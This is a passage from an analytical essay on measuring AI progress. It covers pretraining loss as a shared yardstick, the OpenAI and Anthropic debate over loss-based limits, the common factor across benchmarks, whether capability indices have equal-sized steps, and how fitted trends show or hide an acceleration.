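The tester still has to choose which text to measure loss on. Low loss on one kind of text may not mean low loss on another, so Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned this choice because recent models train more on code and may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text, which would be equivalent to training on the test task.

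Models also differ in their *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose another model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and the model gives "choc" a probability of 1/8 and then "olate" a probability close to 1. It predicts the sentence as well as the first model, but its loss is 1.04 instead of 1.39 because the same total is averaged over four tokens instead of three. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

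Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would be 0.877 with the old tokenizer. The chart would then omit most of GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4, which had a loss of 0.91.

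Finally, models predict text better when they are given more of the text that precedes it. A current model can process a whole program, far more than GPT-3 could, and the extra text helps it predict how a line will end. A fair comparison gives every model the same amount of preceding text. These choices are much easier to standardise than a scaffold, but the tester has to make and report them.

### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

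In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. If that is right, perplexity tracks the source of most other progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to use perplexity to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

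As evidence that loss matters, Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. According to overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These differences look small. If the figures are averages per token, as in Raschka's explanation, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%. That probability rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and would reach 50% at 0.69. A loss value alone doesn't show which abilities a model should have, so OpenAI could link 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after it had seen the mathematics. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted where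 on this scale particular capabilities would appear.

Loss has an advantage over training compute, another common basis for proposed limits, because it also reflects better algorithms and data. That matters more if companies are improving their models without using much more compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training.

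The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, got these rates by fitting two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had listed, leaving out an unreleased one. Other reasonable fits give a ratio from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about METR's work.

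The bend may reflect OpenAI's schedule more than the pace of discovery. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. From early 2024 to November 2026, the two fitted lines fall by an average of about 0.06 a year, which is still faster than 0.022 but far from a sevenfold jump.

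### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in response. It runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has doubts about using it as the basis for a limit.

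OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss values can't be compared directly. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a lower number doesn't mean a better model (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Slopes also depend on the text and the unit, although *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that they can still be compared. If one company's tokens are 20% longer than the other's, its loss will be about 20% higher for the same quality of prediction, and its yearly fall will be about 20% larger. The timing of a bend is therefore safer to compare than its steepness. METR notes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

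Kaplan mainly objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To show this, Kaplan compares loss with AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and adds internal benchmarks. The table gives the figures as oaoage reports them. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
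|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the loss difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to less than one point, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

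Some of the gap also comes from inference budget. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so they use many more tokens per question than GPT-4o does. The training taught them to use those tokens well, and the budget during the test let them do so. The loss figures show that neither part of the gap came from better text prediction, but they don't show how much came from the training and how much from the budget.

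Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss without changing what the model can do, by organising training or formatting the evaluation differently. For example, suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 is altered so that on one token in a hundred it gives the right answer a probability of only one in a million. Its loss rises to 0.89, not far from GPT-4's, although it may be just as useful as before. Until now companies have had little reason to do this, since they used loss mainly for their own research, but a limit would give them a reason.

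The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Both are arguments against a limit and don't affect the use of loss as a record of past progress. Reinforcement learning does affect that use, because a chart of OpenAI's loss alone would show little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

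The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed pace at the same time. A METR research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, offers a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indices let them use tokens flexibly. Gains in that skill could have kept the indices rising while loss was flat, so a later fall in loss need not change their pace. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

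### How much capability grows at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but a few selected models can't show how fast this usually happens. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated the rate for reasoning models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The study used every such model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the researchers' machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

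Ivanov measured each base model's loss on nine datasets of web text, code and miscellaneous material. All of it was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it, and a correction for tokenizers made the values comparable. The study then fitted

$$\text{ECI}_m = a - b\,L_m + c\,d_m$$

where $L_m$ is the base model's loss and $d_m$ is the finished model's release date in years. The number of interest is $c$, the yearly rise in ECI among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula fits the 19 models well, explaining 90% of the variance in their ECI scores.

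For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for frontier trends to open-weight reasoning models and found that their frontier rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models, a limit on loss would leave AI progress at about half its current speed. Measuring loss on only web text or only code barely changed the result. This weakens Ord's objection only somewhat, because Ivanov's models and code are not OpenAI's.

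The 52% is less precise than it looks. The release date stands for everything that improved over time apart from the base model's predictions, including post-training, larger inference budgets, better scaffolds and closer preparation for the benchmarks. ECI takes each model's best score across settings, so if newer models were tested in more settings, some of the 6.9 points would come from testing effort. Errors in measuring loss would also inflate the figure. Newer models tend to have lower loss, so the fit would attribute some of the base model's improvement to the release date.

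Transferring the estimate to closed models is harder still, and Ivanov is unsure whether it is possible. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so their 22-point difference at nearly equal loss is about 24 points a year. The three Sonnets gained 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year. Both rates are at least double Ivanov's 6.9. But Kaplan picked these models to make a point, and AECI isn't identical to ECI. The OpenAI pair also spans the arrival of reasoning models, a one-time jump that Ivanov's sample excludes because it contains only models that already reason. Under an actual limit, companies would move people and compute from pretraining to post-training, which could raise the rate at fixed loss above any in the historical data.

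### What loss can compare across years

Loss is well suited to comparing the base models that one company trained in different years. If the company measures loss on the same text, with the same amount of preceding context and a correction for tokenizer differences, a fall in loss is good evidence that its pretraining has improved. Outsiders can make the same comparison across companies for models with public base weights, including models too old and weak to score on modern benchmarks. For closed models, they have to rely on what each company publishes.

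Pretraining loss avoids elicitation, but it also leaves out much of what the finished model can do. o3's skill at long reasoning comes from training and is part of what every user gets, just like its knowledge of programming. A customary-effort, equal-effort or best-effort comparison of the finished models would include that skill, whereas o3 and GPT-4o have practically the same pretraining loss.

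Pretraining loss and a capability index can be used together to roughly separate progress associated with better prediction from other progress. In Ivanov's data, about 6.4 of the 13.3 points gained each year are associated with better prediction. The remaining 6.9 combine what developers added after pretraining with what testers added during the test. Separating those two still requires running the same finished models in more than one set-up.

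## Whether capability is one number, and whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Even if every model gets the same testing effort, a trend line of AI capability depends on assuming that a single number describes a model well enough and that a ten-point gain is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, but what counts as an equal gain is partly a matter of convention.

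### The common factor across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run with the same set-up. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79.

*Principal component analysis* summarises such patterns by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Zhu's data, this first component captured 79% of the variance and was the only one larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which captured 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first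 component usually captures 40–60% of the variance in human cognitive tests.

A strong common factor doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

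Data from several years make the two even harder to tell apart. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models from the same year, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of each skill rises by 1 a year. Within a year, the first component captures 50% of the variance, the least possible with two tests. Across five years of models, the skills correlate at 0.67, which raises the first component's share to 83%. The extra 33 points come entirely from both skills improving over time.

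Real data contain some of this effect. In Zhu's sample, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error on the drop includes zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that, for older open models, the dominant factor seemed to stand in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better.

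A single index can summarise past progress in either world, but in the contingent world it will stop being a good summary if developers start focusing on some skills and neglecting others.

### Where one number falls short

Burnham also found a second component in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though it was borderline significant. The first component had captured about half of the variance. The second had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

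Ho and colleagues found similar misfits on particular benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their single capability number predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues' *AI Cartography* (2026) used a much larger sample, testing six possible structures on answers from more than 4,000 open models to items from six benchmarks. The preferred structure has a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It ranked a correct held-out answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single factor. A structure that treated the benchmarks as unrelated predicted answers about as well but didn't reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks.

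The factors responded to different kinds of development. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 1.05 units on the general factor and almost no change on the instruction-following factor. Instruction tuning was associated with a gain of 1.8 units on instruction following and, less reliably, a loss of 1.0 on a test of informal reasoning. When models were ranked by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A single number is therefore least reliable for picking the very best model. Many of these models are variants of the same few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

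A single scale fails more obviously when it includes people. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and score close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can reproduce both orderings. The independent rebuild of Epoch's index that included human test-takers therefore replaced the single score with scores for four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. By late August 2026, it put the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on agent tasks, but still below human experts on abstract puzzles. The data were too sparse to give one answer without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

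Some evidence also suggests that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give about 60%.

A second dimension of capability can be real but make little practical difference. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split MMLU into science and non-science questions and estimated that the two abilities correlate at 0.965. Assuming two abilities still gave better predictions of about 700,000 held-out answers than assuming one. In Zhu's study, an average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on a held-out test of economically useful work, and using three factors raised this to 81%. With a different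 family of prediction methods, which fitted less well, the average did better than the three factors. A single number loses little information about which models are broadly stronger, but it loses more in comparisons between leading models, or between models and people.

### How a change in the mix of tests moves the index

A single number can also mislead about trends when skills grow at different rates and testers change what they test. In this example, knowledge improves by 0.2 units a year and agent skill by 0.8, and the index averages the two, weighting each by its share of the tests.

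| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain in 2025 | Gain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent skill | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Index, always 80% knowledge tests | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Index, always 20% knowledge tests | 1.00 | 1.68 | 2.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Index, 80%, then 50%, then 20% knowledge tests | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

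Both skills improve steadily, and the index also rises steadily with either fixed mix. With the changing mix, progress seems to speed up, and in 2026 the index rises faster than either skill.

Epoch's index doesn't average scores in this way, but it can have the same problem. If testers run agent benchmarks mainly on new models, an old model's capability estimate depends mostly on knowledge tests and a new model's mostly on agent tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suspects that something like this happened after 2023, when many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, as one would expect if the scale had shifted towards skills in which new models are strong. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.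 The newer benchmarks may simply separate models better, which the fit would handle correctly. Most test results also come from recent models, which score near the top of older benchmarks, and that could make the older slopes look shallow.

### The argument that capability has no interval scale

Even if one number were enough, we would still need to know what a step on the scale means. On an *interval scale*, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as warming from 20°C to 30°C. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for its index, that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues in six steps that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

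1. Claims that progress is fast, slowing or exponential need a scale with equal steps. Claims that one model is better than another need only an order.
2. A score is an imperfect measure of what a test measures, which is in turn an imperfect stand-in for the ability people care about. The order usually survives both imperfections, but distances survive only if both links are almost exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.
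3. In a fitted index, distances depend on the assumed curve between capability and score. With the usual S-shaped curve and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%.
4. Putting many benchmarks on one scale requires the curve to have the same shape for all of them, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis finds this doubtful. Without it, the scores determine only an order.
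5. Some measures have natural units, such as minutes of human work or the error in predicting text. But they measure something other than capability, and nobody knows the formula that connects the two.
6. The numbers can therefore show which models are better, but not by how much.

The mathematics of the fitted index supports the main point. Replace each model's capability $C_m$ with $K_m = e^{C_m}$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ with $Q_b = e^{D_b}$. The benchmark formula then becomes

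$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{K_m^{\alpha_b}}{K_m^{\alpha_b} + Q_b^{\alpha_b}}$$

Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. Scores depend on the difference between capability and difficulty in the original version and on their ratio in the new one. The table applies this change, and its opposite, to a model series that gains 0.5 units a year.

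| Year | Original scale $C$ | Exponentiated, $e^C$ | Logarithm, $\ln C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 1.10 |
| Gain in the first year | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Gain in the last year | 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.18 |

The same five models show steady, accelerating or slowing progress depending on which of three scales is used, but their order is the same on all three. METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of Epoch's index, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

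Researchers disagree about how to classify such scales. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item response theory as its example of an interval scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a dispute about this among testing specialists. Some hold that it is meaningful to say one student's odds of a correct answer are twice another's. Others reply that any change to the fitted abilities that keeps their order gives an equally valid model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the testing theorist Frederic Lord for this point.

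### How far the argument goes

As Lewis accepts, the choice of curve in step 3 matters less than it may seem. Epoch's index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so most reasonable curves would give a chart of roughly the same shape. A different curve would mainly change the small gaps between neighbouring models.

The result depends more on step 4. If the curve for harder benchmarks differed systematically from the curve for easier ones, the whole trend could bend while the fit still looked good. In principle, data can show which curve is right. Chess rating systems switched to the logistic curve because the earlier one had predicted too few upsets. But the two chess curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%, where AI benchmark results are noisy.

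Common sense rules out some scales. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these releases would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any exponential trend has this consequence, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. Taking the logarithm of the minutes avoids this problem and makes the step 1.3 doublings.

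Intuition is much less helpful with plausible scales. Lewis says that on Ho and colleagues' scale, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people were more impressed by the earlier improvement. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the estimates for older models. Lewis thinks the distances simply reflect the assumptions of the fit. The benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right.

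However, the conclusion in step 6 is somewhat too strong. Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a unit, just as they can see that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. It can therefore be reasonable to claim that one generation of models improved far more than another if this holds on every plausible scale, but claiming that progress sped up by 30% requires a justified unit.

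In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob doubts that distortions cancel out across a large collection of benchmarks, because benchmark makers choose similar kinds of task for similar reasons. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

### Three ways to fix the size of a step

One reply to Lewis is to define a step by something outside the index, most simply by predicted benchmark scores. With the slopes that Epoch AI publishes, a ten-point rise anywhere on the index multiplies a model's predicted odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. This gives the step an exact meaning, but that meaning differs for each benchmark and describes success on benchmark questions rather than capability in general.

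*Human time* defines a step by the length of task that a model can do. Vaintrob regards this as one of the more natural units. Lewis agrees that time is a real quantity but suspects that the exponential growth reflects people more than AI, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Studies of human test-takers partly support this, since differences in ability tend to multiply completion times. If that is right, equal ratios of human time are closer to equal steps in capability than equal numbers of minutes are. Ratios are still imperfect, because METR's tasks hardly become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes.

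*Training compute* defines a step by how much more computing a developer would need to get the same gain without changing its methods. This is useful for measuring efficiency. But as Lewis points out, a method that makes training ten times as efficient doesn't make the resulting model ten times as capable.

These definitions can lead to very different conclusions about the same models. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65. The table converts these scores using Ho and colleagues' average relationships between capability, human time and training compute. The second row uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2.

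| Unit | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Second gain relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.1 times |
| Percentage points on one benchmark | 23 | 16 | 0.7 times |
| Minutes of human work | 19 | 158 | 8 times |
| Training compute, as multiples of GPT-4's | 17 | 500 | 29 times |

Depending on which of these measures is used, the later gain was smaller than the earlier one, about equal to it, or many times larger. Taking logarithms of the last two rows would give 1.1 again, but only because the conversions assume that the logarithms of time and compute rise linearly with capability.

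Lewis prefers economic measures such as revenue, prices and employment, which matter in themselves and have clear units. But these measures also depend on much besides the models, including how quickly companies adopt them. Extrapolating a trend can also be unsafe even when its unit is clear. One reader responded that Anthropic's revenue, if extrapolated, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

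### Equal accuracy, different capability

The choice of measure also affects comparisons on a single test. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every reported score assumes a theory of what capability is. An average score treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory lets questions differ in how informative they are, so two models with the same accuracy can get different estimates of their latent ability.

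Suppose a test has four items of equal difficulty, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. One model solves only the steep items and another solves only the shallow ones, so both score 50%. Under the two-parameter formula, the first model's most likely ability is about 0.86 units above the items' difficulty and the second's is about 0.86 units below it, because the formula gives each steep item four times the weight of a shallow one. With equal slopes, as in the Rasch model, the two abilities would be the same.

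Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language tasks, using several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and estimated latent ability generally ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, yet its estimated ability was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder. Two further methods estimated separate skills from the same answers. Their scores for social reasoning clearly differed from each other, because one method attributed some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge.

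The right measure depends on the purpose. A company that wants to automate a fixed set of tasks needs to know a model's accuracy on those tasks, and giving extra weight to the most informative questions would make the score less useful. A researcher comparing models that took different tests needs an estimate of latent ability. Separate skill estimates are better for judging a particular danger or job, provided there are enough data to support them.

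Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a short "Evaluation Card" with each result, explaining what a higher score means, whether the tasks require different skills, and which sources of variation they held fixed. Phrasing, settings and context belong on the card because they shift AI scores systematically instead of adding random noise that averages out. Evaluators would also report whether the conclusion holds under another theory of capability. For a claim about the speed of progress, a useful way to check this is to redraw the trend with a fixed mix of tests and with the scale stretched at the top or the bottom.

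## How the choice of method changes conclusions about trends

Most claims about the pace of AI progress use a capability scale, a line fitted to scores on it, and a selection of models. Changing these choices one at a time shows which claims depend on them.

### How fast the frontier moves

Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.55 capability units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) by fitting a straight line through the models released since 2023 that set a new record. When they added the sparse results from before 2023, about 100 scores, the rate fell to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). The intervals barely overlap because each measures only how widely the models scatter around the line and doesn't account for the choice of starting year. That choice matters about as much as the choice of benchmarks, since randomly dropping benchmarks moved the rate by up to about 0.1 in most cases.

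Growth rates of 0.55 and 0.42 units per year lead to forecasts that are 0.39 units apart after three years. Under the formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, the higher forecast gives a horizon about four times as long as the lower one.

The figure of 0.55 may also be an average of two speeds. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the best fit had a slope of 0.352 per year until April 2024 and 0.689 per year afterwards. Weighted by the length of each phase between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2025, these average 0.55. A forecaster who believes in the bend should therefore extrapolate at about 0.69 per year, rather than the 0.55 given by a single straight line. A straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

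### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues tested how far to trust such a bend by simulating AI progress with a known trend. They generated models and benchmarks, gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and ran their usual procedure on the results. The procedure picks the break date that fits best, then counts an acceleration if the later slope is steeper than the earlier one by a set factor. When the true trend was steady, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

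With that many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence on its own. Even if the procedure catches every true doubling of speed, someone who gave a doubling a 50% chance should raise that only to 72% after an alarm, and someone who began at 20% should go to 40%. The real data didn't quite trigger an alarm, because the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one and the threshold was 2.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on its own index (ECI) with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It estimated that the frontier's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, with the break on 8 April 2024. A line with a break fit better than a straight line in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new growth rate to the old, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

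That range of dates ends just before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Reasoning models may still have played a part, because the fit forces the two segments to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, drew separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A continuous line that follows both must therefore bend at that point, even though the jump that causes the bend came months later, when the first reasoning models were released.

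Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including smooth exponential growth, by how well each predicted results it was not fitted to. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so the report does not settle on a growth rate. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

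The fourth measure, built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have probably not trained their models for this set-up. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could have gone unnoticed.

The slow earlier rate depends heavily on one model. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models has ten points, and only GPT-4 dates from before 2024. Refitting the line to the other nine gives 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, which reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, since the frontier on this index rose by only 0.3 points in the year after its release. Epoch's older data also suggest a slow period, with a gain of 8 points in the two years after GPT-3.5. But the early scores are uncertain, with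 90% intervals of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 121 to 130 for GPT-4, so the evidence that progress was slow before 2024 is much weaker than the evidence that it was fast afterwards.

### Reasoning models as better models or as more elicitation

Epoch AI points out that heavier use of reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets, and models that write out their reasoning before answering all arrived within a few months of each other. Reinforcement learning changes the model, a larger inference budget is a form of elicitation, and written reasoning needs both the training and the larger budget.

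The table shows how much this matters. It uses the two lines from Epoch's September analysis and covers March 2023 to June 2026.

| What counts as elicitation | Gain due to the models | Points per year | Did the models improve faster after 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 points | 12.0 | Yes, from 6 to 14 a year, plus a jump |
| The jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 | 34 points | 10.6 | Yes, from 6 to 14 a year |
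| Everything above the old non-reasoning line | 21 points | 6.4 | No |

Epoch AI's data give some idea of the size of the effect. Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model on the same day in July 2025. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version 139.0, a gap of 5.7 points. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6, a gap of 15. The last row of the table extends the old non-reasoning line on the assumption that it continued, and both of the lower scores are within a point of that extended line.

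These pairs are only suggestive. GPT-5.5 Instant may also be a smaller model. Kimi K2, another model from July 2025 without a long reasoning mode, was more than two points above the old line. Developers trained the two Qwen versions differently, so the gap between their scores reflects differences in training as well as in the number of tokens used.

Elicitation can't account for the whole gap. If token budgets were the only difference, testers could raise GPT-4's scores to the newer models' level by letting it use more tokens, yet METR's agents built on GPT-4 stopped improving at 500,000 tokens. The ability to use millions of tokens to improve an answer is a capability of the newer models. But if budgets kept growing between 2024 and 2026, elicitation accounts for some of the gap, because part of the gain of 14 points a year came from using more tokens per answer.

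The first row is correct for a customary-effort comparison, and what users could get from AI did improve faster after 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. The growth rate for the models alone is somewhere between 6 and 14 points a year. Testers could narrow that range by running every reasoning model since o1 at several fixed token budgets.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The report introduced the AECI, a version of Epoch's index meant to help people notice an acceleration in AI capabilities. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

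Anthropic fitted one line to its record-setting models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (15.5 points a year before, 28.8 after) and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6 (15.7 before, 67.4 after).

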